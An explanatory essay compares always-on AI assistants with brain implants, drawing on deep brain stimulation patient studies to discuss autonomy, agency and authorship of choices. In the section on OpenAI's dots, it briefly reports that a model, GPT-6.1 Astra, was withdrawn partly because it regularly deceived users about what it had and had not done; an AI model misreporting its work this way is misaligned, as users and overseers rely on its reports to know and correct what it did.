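# Always-On AI Assistants and User Authorship: What Brain Implants Show About Whose Choices Are Being Made

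## What is an always-on assistant, and why compare it with a brain implant?

An always-on assistant is an AI system that keeps running between requests, remembers its user, and suggests or takes actions the user did not ask for. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched one in September or October 2026. People give these systems access to their mail, calendars, files and sometimes their money. The systems take part in decisions all day, such as which invitation to refuse, when to complain about a bill, and how to answer a lawyer.

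People with certain brain implants have lived with a comparable arrangement for decades. Some implants deliver current to regions of the brain that affect movement or mood, and others turn brain activity into text or speech. Either way, a device takes part in what a person feels, says or does. Researchers in neuroethics, the study of moral questions about brain technology, have collected these patients' accounts. Some patients felt that the device had made them themselves again, while others stopped recognizing their choices as their own. Their experience may help with a question that now concerns many more people, which is whether a choice is still your own when you make it with a device that reads you and acts on you.

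### Muse, dots and Duet

All three assistants run on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot is a language model with a message box, and it replies when someone writes and does nothing in between. An agent is a language model with tools (a browser, an email account, a calendar) and ordinary software that feeds the result of each step back to the model so that it can produce the next. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, illustrates the difference with an email. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can in principle read a coworker's message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the reply. The second of these steps is the delicate one, because a guess about the user's wishes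 replaces the user's own decision.

Meta released Muse on 8 September to adults in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud that holds the agent and the user's data. The user states a goal, and Muse helps draw up a plan, then works on it after the user has closed the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. The user controls what Muse watches by choosing which apps to connect and how much access to allow, and can, for instance, let it read email but not send it. Muse remembers details that the user mentioned only once, and can be told to forget particular things. In Meta's examples of how it uses this memory, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and takes account of friends' dietary restrictions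 before it sends the invitations.

OpenAI launched dots three weeks later, on 29 September, at first for customers on its more expensive plans. Each dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. It monitors ongoing work, suggests or completes the next steps, and carries context between ChatGPT and the workplace messaging programs Slack and Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* reads "Dots are an extension of you." The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), is bolder. In it, OpenAI uses the word *bunshin*, a double or other self, and promises that a dot will learn its user's preferences, way of thinking and standard of work. The company writes that users will feel the real value of dots when work arrives before they think to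 ask for it, looking as though they had finished it themselves. In that situation, a person might have trouble telling whose work it was.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper plan, around the world. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples. A dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It also looks for apartments within a budget and spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event. Users assign some such tasks in advance. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), for example, describes a standing assignment to watch an internet bill. The television refund seems different, because the idea of getting the money back came from the dot.

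*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes what a test dot did for Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. The dot, which Newton named Kicker, declined a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget papers. Newton was impressed. But users depend heavily on an agent's own reports to know what it did, and the day before the launch OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. According to the same article, dots require a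 subscription, whereas Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta will earn money when Muse's suggestions end in a purchase.

Anthropic released Duet on 21 October as a research preview, an early version for a limited group of subscribers (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Duet* describes it as an agent for the inbox, the calendar and unfinished business. Duet starts with what the user's Claude chatbot has already stored about them. Users can inspect, edit and delete these memories, which exclude topics such as health and beliefs unless the user turns them on (Anthropic, 2026). Every morning, Duet sends a summary of what needs attention, with next steps already drafted. After that, it messages the user only when it judges that something needs them.

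In Anthropic's demonstration, Duet works for the head of a small café company. It has built a 41-item checklist for a new location from the company's last two openings, filled in a health permit form, drafted refunds for the weekend's wrong orders, and rebuilt the slides for an investor meeting. It has also researched the investors and drafted answers to questions they may ask. The owner approves a $640 permit fee, complains that slide 6 is too busy, accepts Duet's suggested fix, and tells Duet to send the slides. After the fee goes through, Duet asks the county for an inspection date, apparently without instructions. The business is fictional and the exchange is an advertisement, so it is evidence of little beyond what Anthropic thinks customers want. Still, if an investor asked who had prepared the presentation, the owner could claim little beyond criticizing one slide and accepting Duet's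 fix.

The companies want these systems to be part of everyday life. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written of an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on its owner's relationships, health, career and finances, as Ortutay reports. By 22 October, Zuckerberg was saying that more than 10 million people had used Muse, according to Fortune, though that figure does not distinguish people who have tried it from those who rely on it. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes Anthropic as racing for a place in users' daily routines.

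### Implants that stimulate and implants that read

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen region of the brain. A surgeon places the electrodes and runs a wire under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest, which often sends more than a hundred small electrical pulses a second. Doctors use DBS mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and more rarely for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Researchers have also tried it for depression. Treating tremor with DBS can also change a patient's mood or motivation, partly because the regions that control movement lie close to circuits that affect both.

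Most stimulators have been open-loop devices, which run at settings people choose. At a clinic visit, a doctor or nurse adjusts the strength, rate and length of the pulses, watches the effect, and adjusts again. The patient may take home a controller that allows changes within limits. Between adjustments, the generator delivers the same pulses whether the patient is asleep, working or arguing.

A closed-loop device measures the body and adjusts its own output in response, like a heater with a thermostat. An open-loop device is like a heater with only a dial. In Parkinson's disease, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second tends to grow stronger when the patient is stiff and slow. A closed-loop stimulator can track that rhythm through its electrodes and raise or lower the current as the rhythm strengthens or fades. In epilepsy, a device can detect the electrical pattern that comes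 before or at the start of a seizure and respond with a short burst of pulses. Clinicians set the thresholds and limits in both cases, but neither they nor the patient chooses the individual adjustments, which the patient may not notice.

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, turns recorded brain activity into text, speech, movement or warnings. For example, when a person who cannot speak tries to say a sentence, electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that normally controls the mouth and tongue. A program trained on that person's recordings then converts the activity into words on a screen. Other BCIs move a cursor or a robotic arm, or warn of an approaching seizure. Some speech BCIs include a language model that helps pick the most likely words, so the two technologies in this comparison partly overlap.

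### What makes a coupling tight

Brain implants and always-on assistants may both be tightly coupled to their users, meaning that the device continuously reads the person, adapts to them and acts on them, so that each shapes the other. A hammer also takes part in what its owner does, but it has no such link, and nobody doubts that the owner drove the nail. The features of tight coupling are easier to consider one at a time, because a device can have some without the others.

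An always-on assistant and a closed-loop brain stimulator both run continuously, so they can influence a person who isn't thinking about them, and the person can't easily compare life with and without them. Both also read the user's state. The stimulator does this through electrodes. The assistant has no access to the brain, but it can learn a good deal about what someone wants, fears and puts off from months of messages, appointments and purchases. Either device may then adapt to what it reads, so that it and the user influence each other. For example, an assistant that learns its user's taste in emails writes drafts to suit that taste. The user approves them, perhaps with small changes, and the assistant treats the approvals as further evidence of the user's taste. After a year, it may be hard to say how much of that taste came from the drafts.

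The device may also act before the user asks. If it raises a subject itself, it has already determined what the user will be thinking about, even if it then waits for permission, as all three products do for some sensitive steps. A tool that waits for a request at least lets the user decide whether there is a choice to make.

Finally, the device may be hard to remove. Taking out an implant requires surgery, and switching it off can bring the symptoms back. Anyone can close an account with an AI company in a few minutes, but what the user would lose by leaving builds up slowly. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes how this begins. The dot, which Voorhees named Puck, started with almost no access and asked for more as tasks required it. Voorhees found the pace natural, which made it comfortable to keep extending what Puck could do, and within days was using it more and more. All the work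 ran through one long conversation that Voorhees could not search. This does not amount to dependence, and it covers only a few days, but each permission and each errand adds something that the user would have to rebuild or do without.

| | Runs continuously | Reads the user's state | Adapts to it | Acts before the user asks | Costly to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-setting stimulator (open-loop) | Yes | No | No; clinicians change the settings | Delivers current unasked, but never picks the moment | Yes: surgery, and symptoms may return |
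| Self-adjusting stimulator (closed-loop) | Yes | Yes, from signals in the body | Yes, within limits clinicians set | Yes | Yes, for the same reasons |
| Chatbot with memory | No | Partly, from chats, files and connected apps | Partly, from one chat to the next | No | A little |
| Always-on assistant | Yes | Yes, from messages, calendars and apps | Yes | Yes, with approval for some actions | More so the longer it runs |

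The chatbot would have scored lower a few years ago. ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system meant to keep such memories up to date over several years of use. So the step from a chatbot to an always-on assistant is smaller than the product launches suggest. The main difference is that the assistant runs all the time and acts without waiting for a prompt. This only partly overlaps with the step from a fixed-setting to a self-adjusting stimulator, which adds the ability to read brain signals, adapt to them and choose when to act.

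### Autonomy, sense of agency and authorship

The question "Is the choice still theirs?" can mean at least three things. People have autonomy when they govern their lives by values and reasons they accept as their own. They have a sense of agency when they experience themselves as causing something, either as an immediate feeling or as a later judgement ("yes, that was my doing"). They have authorship of a choice or a text when it comes from their own aims and judgement. The three usually occur together in daily life, so people seldom need separate words for them.

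Suppose Ana, a teacher, wants to keep her evenings for her family. A colleague invites her to chair a committee that meets on Thursday nights, and her assistant drafts a refusal. Between lessons, she glances at the first line and taps "send." She sent the message herself, so she has a sense of agency, and if asked, she will say she turned the committee down. Her autonomy has not obviously suffered either, since the refusal fits a value she holds. But her authorship is weak, because she never considered whether this committee might deserve an exception and did not write the words.

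Now change the story. A month earlier Ana thought the matter through and told the assistant to refuse anything after six o'clock, and it refuses the committee while she is asleep. This time she feels nothing, though in the morning she may look at the log and judge the refusal to be her own doing. The choice came from her aims and her judgement, so she has a better claim to be its author than she had when she tapped the button. (The wording is still not hers. A person can be the author of a choice without being the author of the text that announces it.)

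Ana might also answer the invitation without the assistant. She thinks about it, decides that she would rather not disappoint a colleague, and accepts in her own words. She feels that she made the choice, and she did. But if she does this ten times in a year, she will spend those evenings on things she values less than her family. Her autonomy then suffers, even though a single choice may not affect it, because autonomy depends on how her life goes over time.

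These cases matter for the evidence because some of these things are much easier to measure than others. An experimenter can ask people how much in control they felt. If they report feeling in control, their sense of agency is intact, but Ana's tap on the button shows that this may be weak evidence of authorship.

### What the comparison has to show

The likeness between a stimulator and an app is easy to overstate, so this section asks a narrower question, whether tight coupling with a device changes how people relate to their own choices, whatever the device is made of. If it does, patients whose stimulators adjust themselves should report troubles or benefits that patients with fixed settings do not. Always-on assistants should affect their users' beliefs and decisions in ways that an ordinary chatbot does not, or at least more strongly. Both these patients and these users should sometimes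 misjudge how much of a result was their own doing. If implant patients' troubles depend instead on where the electrode sits and how strong the current is, and not on whether the device adjusts itself, then users of assistants can learn much less from the patients' experience.

Some differences between implants and assistants will remain whatever studies find. Implant patients were seriously ill, consented to surgery, and had a clinical team to call, while most people who set up an assistant want to save some time. The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that the two devices work differently. An implant delivers current, which can alter a person's mood or drive without giving them a reason or a chance to disagree before it takes effect. An assistant acts mostly through words, which its user can read, doubt and reject. It would take a separate argument to show that this difference defeats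 the comparison, since a person can also accept words without reading them, and an assistant that has already sent an email did not rely on persuading its user.

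## What happened to people whose implants changed their moods and choices?

For more than twenty years, doctors and philosophers have argued about a Dutch patient whose stimulator relieved his movement symptoms but made him manic. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reported the case of the 62-year-old, who had advanced Parkinson's disease. His electrodes were in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement and is a common target for DBS. Three years after the operation he developed mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. The doctors who admitted him traced the mania to the stimulation and tried a mood-stabilizing drug, which did not help.

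Next they changed the stimulator's settings. His mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between kept his mood steady and also let him move well enough. According to *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), he had once had some range of settings between too little current and too much, but it narrowed as the disease progressed.

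That left him two options. He could go without the stimulation and live in a nursing home, severely disabled but of sound mind. Or he could keep it and be able to move acceptably and manage everyday tasks such as washing and dressing, but he would be manic and have to live on a long-stay psychiatric ward.

The doctors also had to decide when to ask him. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) quotes a standard definition of competence from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A competent patient can understand the relevant information, judge it by their own values, intend an outcome, and tell the doctors what they want. The Dutch patient lacked the judgement this requires while he was manic, but had it without stimulation. After a long ethical evaluation, the doctors accepted that he could decide about his own treatment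 while the stimulation was off. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward. The regional psychiatric hospital then admitted him under a legal commitment, which is normally used for patients who refuse to be there, although he had asked for it.

While he could think clearly, the man chose a life in which he would not. Philosophers still disagree about whether that makes the choice his own. The case does not entirely support the comparison with AI assistants. His stimulator was an open-loop device and his state of mind followed the current, so a device can evidently do serious harm to a person's judgement without tight coupling. But the current did not simply switch his competence on and off. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) uses the case to argue that doctors should consult such patients with the device both on and off. It describes his decline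 as following the activation of the stimulator, but in the original report he had lived with the device for three years before doctors admitted him.

Mania is an uncommon side effect of stimulating the subthalamic nucleus. Beeker and colleagues put the rate at about 4%, and doctors can often end the mania by adjusting the settings, provided that somebody notices it. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who moved far better after surgery and had no complaints. Their families reported damaging behavior typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania. The patients were unaware that their mood had changed, and the hypomania resolved after the settings were changed.

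Adjusting the current does not always end the mania. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose doctors switched his device off. His movement symptoms came back at once, but the mania continued, along with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He stayed in a psychiatric ward as an involuntary patient and went home after six weeks of drug treatment. He and his family then asked the doctors to turn the stimulator back on. The doctors raised the current gradually, and his good mood returned without the mania. He never saw a connection between the stimulation and what had happened to him. If the Dutch patient's mania had persisted in this way, his doctors could not have consulted him as a competent patient.

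### Eighteen people with obsessive-compulsive disorder

A change of mood is usually a side effect of implants for Parkinson's disease, but psychiatric patients get implants partly to change their mood. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) fills people's minds with unwanted thoughts, or drives them to repeat acts such as washing, checking or counting, sometimes for nearly all their waking hours. They generally know that the acts make no sense. The patients in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) had lost control of many of their choices long before they had an implant. One said that a compulsion means acting against your own will, and another compared the urge to the need for air when somebody is holding your head under water.

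The philosopher Sanneke de Haan interviewed 18 of the 42 people then being treated for OCD with deep brain stimulation (DBS) at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. The ten women and eight men were aged 26 to 65 and had had their operations six months to seven and a half years earlier. Their electrodes delivered a continuous pulse to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and motivation. Eleven counted as responders, meaning their scores on a standard scale of OCD symptoms had dropped by at least 35%. The scale did not capture every important change, as some patients whose scores had hardly moved said their lives had become much more bearable, to the point where they no longer felt suicidal.

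De Haan also asked all 18 whether they had changed as a person, and let them decide what that meant. In *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) report that thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed, and one woman felt she had become less herself.

Some patients began to change within minutes of a clinician switching on the current. "I am back again: I can feel myself again," said one patient in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, an earlier article from the same project. Another compared it to suddenly being in love. A third felt happier and less anxious, but also more indifferent, with a sense of "What do I care?"

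A woman whom de Haan calls Lea said her compulsions used to stand in front, with her somewhere behind them. She still had them, but now she was in front and a bit in charge of herself again. This also unnerved her, because she had put herself away for so many years that she did not know who she was, whether she wanted a job, or what her opinions were. One man, who had stopped caring about the news before the operation, now followed it, went to museums with a colleague, and rented films to find out which kind he liked. He credited psychotherapy with part of the change. Another man's older sister told him at a birthday party that she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy of their childhood again, and he liked hearing it.

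A man de Haan calls Adrian, who had developed OCD at 13, made the most dramatic recovery, losing about 95% of his compulsions. He became open and talkative, and his taste in music moved from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He believed he was finally becoming the man he would have been without the illness, and he recognized some of his father's habits in himself. His wife was glad he suffered less, but she felt this was not the man she had married. He spoke to strangers in shops, did not notice when he was annoying people, and talked at length to their friends about DBS research without asking about their lives. When clinicians tried other settings, the compulsions immediately came back. Like the Dutch patient, Adrian could not have the benefit without the other changes, though he saw those changes as part of who he really was.

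The woman who felt less like herself had also responded to the treatment. She had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. She attributed this to her own personality until a therapist who had known her since she was 15 said she had not been like that before. Earlier, the stimulation had increased her sex drive so much that it felt as if someone else were standing next to her, having these urges. Changing the settings fixed that problem, and she felt like herself again. Another participant saw a similar increase as only a side effect that did not belong to them. Other patients experience it as the return of a normal sex life.

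Patients did not always disown the changes they disliked. Janet (again de Haan's name for her) had lost most of her symptoms, but she could no longer concentrate even on a magazine, and she felt that she had lost the creativity she used to put into painting. She now spoke her mind, and had lost friends because of it. She cared less about the people around her. Her mother had died shortly before the operation, and Janet thought that her mother would no longer have recognized her character. She disliked much of this and sometimes wondered whether it was still her. But when de Haan pressed her, she said that she was probably more herself now. She thought the OCD had made her adapt too much to other people. Participants differed over their new assertiveness. Nine felt that it expressed who they were, and three felt that it did not fit them.

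Even someone who reported no change in himself could be surprised by his own behavior. Peter, who had spent about twenty years doing little besides his compulsions, insisted that he was the same person with a different life. Yet he would think "Is that me?" when he heard himself accept an invitation on the spot.

De Haan and colleagues explain the mixture by separating how people act from what they believe and value. Most participants still held the same convictions and enjoyed the same things, but they now laughed out loud, objected when something annoyed them, and went to parties. If this distinction is right, the stimulation gave many of them more autonomy, because they could act on values they already had. Beeker and colleagues make a similar argument about depression, in which patients can often decide what they want but lack the energy to do it. This explanation probably doesn't fit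 everyone, because Janet's loss of interest in other people looks like a change in what she cared about, not just in how freely she showed it.

A smaller study supports the more hopeful view. For *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, Acevedo, Castle and colleagues (2023) interviewed six patients and six carers. The patients again felt more like themselves, and Acevedo and colleagues consider "personality changes" a misleading name for what happened to them.

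### Deteriorative and restorative estrangement

People with Parkinson's disease had given darker accounts. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) traces much of the ethical debate to three papers from the early 2000s. In two of them, patients said they no longer recognized themselves or no longer felt like themselves. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes one patient who felt "like a robot" and another who felt "like an electric doll." But patients and families have also spoken of "a second birth," according to *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?*

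Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017), in *I miss being me*, interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease and named these two directions. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel that they are no longer themselves, and they experience this as a loss. In restorative estrangement, patients feel that they are becoming themselves again after an illness that had made them feel like strangers. The word "estrangement" can fit even a recovery, because Lea and Peter both welcomed what had happened but still had to get used to themselves.

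The distinction is useful because the same outward change can be an intrusion or a restoration. A stronger sex drive was an intrusion for one patient and a return to normal for another, and a doctor could not tell which by measuring the sex drive itself. But the distinction has limits, because a person can only be restored if they have an earlier self to return to. Most people with Parkinson's disease fall ill well into adulthood and can remember one, but Adrian fell ill at 13. When he said that he was becoming the natural Adrian, he was guessing what he would have been like as an adult without the disease. Janet does not fit neatly into either category, because she regarded the changes as her own but wished that some of them had not happened.

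Some patients cannot tell whether their behavior comes from the implant or from themselves. Klein and colleagues (2016), in *Brain-computer interface-based control of closed-loop brain stimulation*, spoke with people who had joined trials of DBS for depression or OCD. One man, who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years, had made a remark that he later thought inappropriate. He wondered whether it came from the device, his depression, or something deeper in himself. The three had blurred so much that he was no longer sure who he was. His complaint differs from feeling like a robot, because his behavior did not feel foreign to him, and that left him unable to tell where it came from.

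### Is there enough evidence?

In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that the field was making far too much of findings such as the estrangement documented in Gilbert's own interviews. In their view, the belief that DBS alters personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and the self had become a story that nobody challenged. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles to see what evidence supported it. Theoretical papers kept multiplying while studies with new patient data remained scarce, and ethicists often discussed the same few case reports. Gilbert and colleagues still regarded the changes as a serious ethical concern and wanted better research. The quality of the evidence matters to patients because someone with severe Parkinson's disease who turns down surgery for fear of becoming somebody else may give up years of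 easier movement.

They were unsure what caused the changes as well as how often they occurred. Parkinson's disease can affect mood and thinking as it advances, and doctors often alter a patient's drugs after surgery. The Amsterdam patients also routinely received cognitive behavioral therapy and close attention from a team of specialists. Recovery brings its own changes, such as free time, new friends, and a spouse who is no longer needed as a nurse. Hope may also play a part. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial of DBS for severe depression in which 3 of 15 patients improved enough to count as responders with the current on, against 2 of 14 who had the implant but received only sham stimulation. Another depression trial did find a difference. The best evidence that the current itself is responsible comes from cases in which changing the settings removes an unwanted trait, as it did for the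 woman with the raised sex drive and the two hypomanic patients.

Several philosophers accepted much of this but still defended their field. Pugh and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that the ethics of DBS for movement disorders should now rest on solid data. But researchers keep trying the treatment on new illnesses and in new brain regions, where there are few data, and results from one group of patients may not carry over to another. Ethicists can help clinicians prepare for such trials before the results are in.

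Gilbert and colleagues wanted better instruments for measuring changes in autonomy, identity and related concepts. In *DBS and Autonomy*, Zuk and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019) argued that building such instruments requires first settling what these terms mean, and they worked through the concept of autonomy as an example of how theorists could do this.

The Amsterdam interviews support them. When de Haan asked people whether they had changed as a person, some said yes, completely, and others said not at all, but both meant that they had become who they really were. A yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded a sharp disagreement. The theorists' definitions of personality would also produce very different counts of how many people had changed. Synofzik and Schlaepfer, whose proposal de Haan and colleagues discuss, include even basic sensory and motor states in personality, so on their view practically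 everyone who benefits from DBS has a changed personality. Witt and colleagues count only changes in a person's core attitudes, and few of the 18 would qualify by that standard. Richter adds that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence while the interviewer means self-determination.

Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which concerns whether someone is literally the same individual as before, from narrative identity, which concerns what sort of person someone is and how they make sense of their life. Pugh argues that deep brain stimulation is very unlikely to threaten numerical identity. Even on Derek Parfit's theory, which ties numerical identity to memories, intentions, beliefs and desires that persist from day to day, a person would have to lose an enormous number of these connections at once to stop being the same individual. So a patient who has "become a different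 person" still owns their house and owes their debts. Narrative identity does change, but Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that it also changes when people divorce or lose a spouse. They see the ethical issue as whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating.

We can use theory to decide what to count, but Gilbert and colleagues were right that someone still has to count it. There is also good reason not to treat the Dutch patient as an extreme version of the others. Bluhm and colleagues, as summarized by Pugh, argue that mania raises a different kind of concern from the adjustment problems patients typically face. The Dutch patient had lost the capacity to make decisions, while Lea, Adrian and Janet had kept it and were trying to work out which of their new habits belonged to them.

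### How common the changes are, and how patients judge them

Beeker and colleagues give at least a rough figure for mania. Many studies of people with OCD mention hypomania in some patients, usually lasting no more than a few days, and one patient developed full mania. Doctors ended these episodes by changing the implant settings.

No comparable figure exists for estrangement. The 13 out of 18 in Amsterdam can't be used as one, because de Haan chose participants for the variety of their experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who had unusual stories or told them well. The sample was suited to finding out what kinds of change occur, and it does show that feeling more oneself is not rare, and that one person can feel more herself in general while finding a particular urge completely foreign. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* adds that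 in many cases nobody notices any effect on the patient's personality or self.

Larger studies have measured behavior more often than selfhood, and their results are mixed. De Haan and colleagues describe a study in which 40 people with Parkinson's disease had become more impulsive, more self-centered and less persistent three months after surgery. Meier and D'Sa cite 2024 research that found changes in how Parkinson's patients respond to risk. But the EARLYSTIM trial, which randomly assigned people with Parkinson's disease to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone, found that stimulation reduced mood swings and the drugs' behavioral side effects, as Mednet reports in *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen*. Parkinson's drugs can also make people impulsive, so the choices of a patient without an implant are not necessarily free of outside influence.

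Patients with OCD mostly approve of the changes, while those with Parkinson's disease are more divided. The OCD patients' approval deserves weight because nobody else knows what it was like to live with their compulsions. But the device may also affect how patients judge the changes. In the study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease, relatives noticed that the patients acted impulsively, but the patients themselves did not report it. De Haan and colleagues compare this to drunkenness, which drunk people seldom see as a problem.

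Twelve of the Amsterdam participants had tried to work out which changes were really theirs. Nine compared their present behavior with what they remembered from before the illness, which was hard for those who had fallen ill as children. Some relied on whether family or friends recognized them. One woman went by how pleased she was with the change. By that test, the two hypomanic patients from 2006 would also have counted their changes as their own.

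Asking the family helps but doesn't settle the matter either, because relatives may never have known the patient without OCD, and they have to live with the results. In the two hypomania cases, the families were right and the patients were wrong. It is much less clear that Adrian or his wife was mistaken, because she was comparing him with the man she had married, and he was comparing himself with a man who had never been ill.

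## What changes when an implant makes adjustments or picks words by itself?

Most of the patients described so far had stimulators with fixed settings. A closed-loop stimulator changes its own current, sometimes within a second. Similarly, a speech BCI often has to choose among several sentences that fit the user's brain signals. The stimulator acts on an estimate of how bad a symptom is, and the speech BCI acts on an estimate of what the person is trying to say. These estimates are sometimes wrong, and usually someone other than the patient has decided how the device responds to them.

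### From brain signal to current

A closed-loop stimulator for Parkinson's disease records the electrical activity around its electrodes and isolates the brain rhythm that accompanies stiffness and slowness. It uses the strength of this rhythm as a biomarker, a stand-in for the stiffness it cannot measure directly. If the rhythm is stronger than a set target, the device raises the current. The new current alters the rhythm, the electrodes record the change, and the cycle repeats.

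In the simplest version, the target is a single threshold. As *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson’s disease?* explains, the device measures the rhythm every 100 milliseconds. If the rhythm stays above the threshold for a set time, usually 200 to 500 milliseconds, the current begins to change and reaches its new level about 250 milliseconds later. Other devices have two thresholds. They raise the current when the rhythm is above the upper one, lower it when the rhythm is below the lower one, and keep it steady in between.

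A clinician finds the frequency at which the patient's brain rhythm is strongest, then sets the threshold by judging what strength is too high. The patient can describe how a setting feels but rarely chooses the frequency or threshold.

Engineers make other choices long before that appointment. Brown (2019), in *Modulating Agency*, argues that the sensors, the software that classifies the signals and the rules for stimulation all reflect their designers' assumptions. For example, to train a program to recognize a symptom, someone may first label recordings as showing the symptom or not, and those labels then determine what the device treats. Brown also describes a design that gives patients more control by letting them adjust the current through deliberate changes in their brain activity. They would have to learn this skill and use it all day, and some would find that a burden.

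If the device detects a symptom that is not there, it delivers too much current, which can cause side effects such as involuntary movements or, in people with OCD, hypomania. If it misses a symptom, it delivers too little and the patient gets worse. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* reports on four patients who tried both continuous and adaptive (closed-loop) stimulation. Three preferred adaptive stimulation. The fourth went back to continuous stimulation because tremor returned when the current fell toward its lower limit.

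That patient could see the tremor. A change in mood is harder to trace, as it was for the man with depression who puzzled over his inappropriate remark. If his implant delivered the same current every day, he could at least rule out a change in current as the reason he acted differently one day. With a self-adjusting device, he would have to check its records to rule that out.

### A mood controller at a funeral

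Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, imagines a woman with a closed-loop stimulator for depression at a close friend's funeral. She notices that she isn't really sad, and that she has said and done something inappropriate. The device had registered her grief as worsening depression and counteracted it. Lavazza adapted the story from a real case that Klein and colleagues reported.

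For example, suppose Ruth's stimulator turns her brain activity into a score from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). In the months after surgery, her clinicians noticed that the score was usually above 60 on days when she was depressed, so they set the threshold for stimulation at 60. At the funeral, her score rises to 75 and the device delivers current. Half an hour later, Ruth is cheerfully telling the widower a joke. Her score has fallen to 45, so the device's records show a successful treatment.

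Ruth's brain activity in grief may resemble her brain activity in depression, in which case a better biomarker would tell them apart. But even if the score measured low mood perfectly, the device would still have done something she would not have wanted. Her mood really was low, but she had a reason to be sad and wanted to be sad that day. A more accurate sensor would not help, because the fault would lie in a target that treats all low mood past a certain level as illness.

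Ruth's clinicians could raise the threshold to 80. The implant would then not treat her at the funeral, but it would also leave her untreated in a bad week when her score was 70. They could instead set it to ignore sadness after a death, but bereavement can trigger an episode of depression, which the implant is meant to treat.

A fixed stimulator might have dulled Ruth's grief just as much, since it would have delivered current at the funeral as at every other hour. A closed-loop device may interfere less with her ordinary feelings over a year because it stays off when her score is low. But it would be most active on the days when she had most reason to be sad, and neither she nor her clinicians would have decided that it should act on the day of the funeral.

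The same problem can arise with happiness. A researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) imagined a patient having a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The device misclassifies the patient's joy as hypomania and turns the current down, and the depression or obsessive thoughts return during the celebration.

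Another interviewee suggested that the device could alert patients before it makes a change and let them override it. Ruth could then have refused the current. But a severely depressed person might also refuse it when she needs it most, and few people would want an alert during a funeral. Muñoz and colleagues recommend that patients and clinicians discuss early on when each of them should step in. They add that patients may name someone close to them who can help. Ruth might, for example, agree in advance that the device should hold its current steady for two days after a death unless her sister calls the clinic. The device would still act without asking her, but it would follow a rule she had thought about, much like the standing instruction that Ana, the teacher in the first section, gave her assistant.

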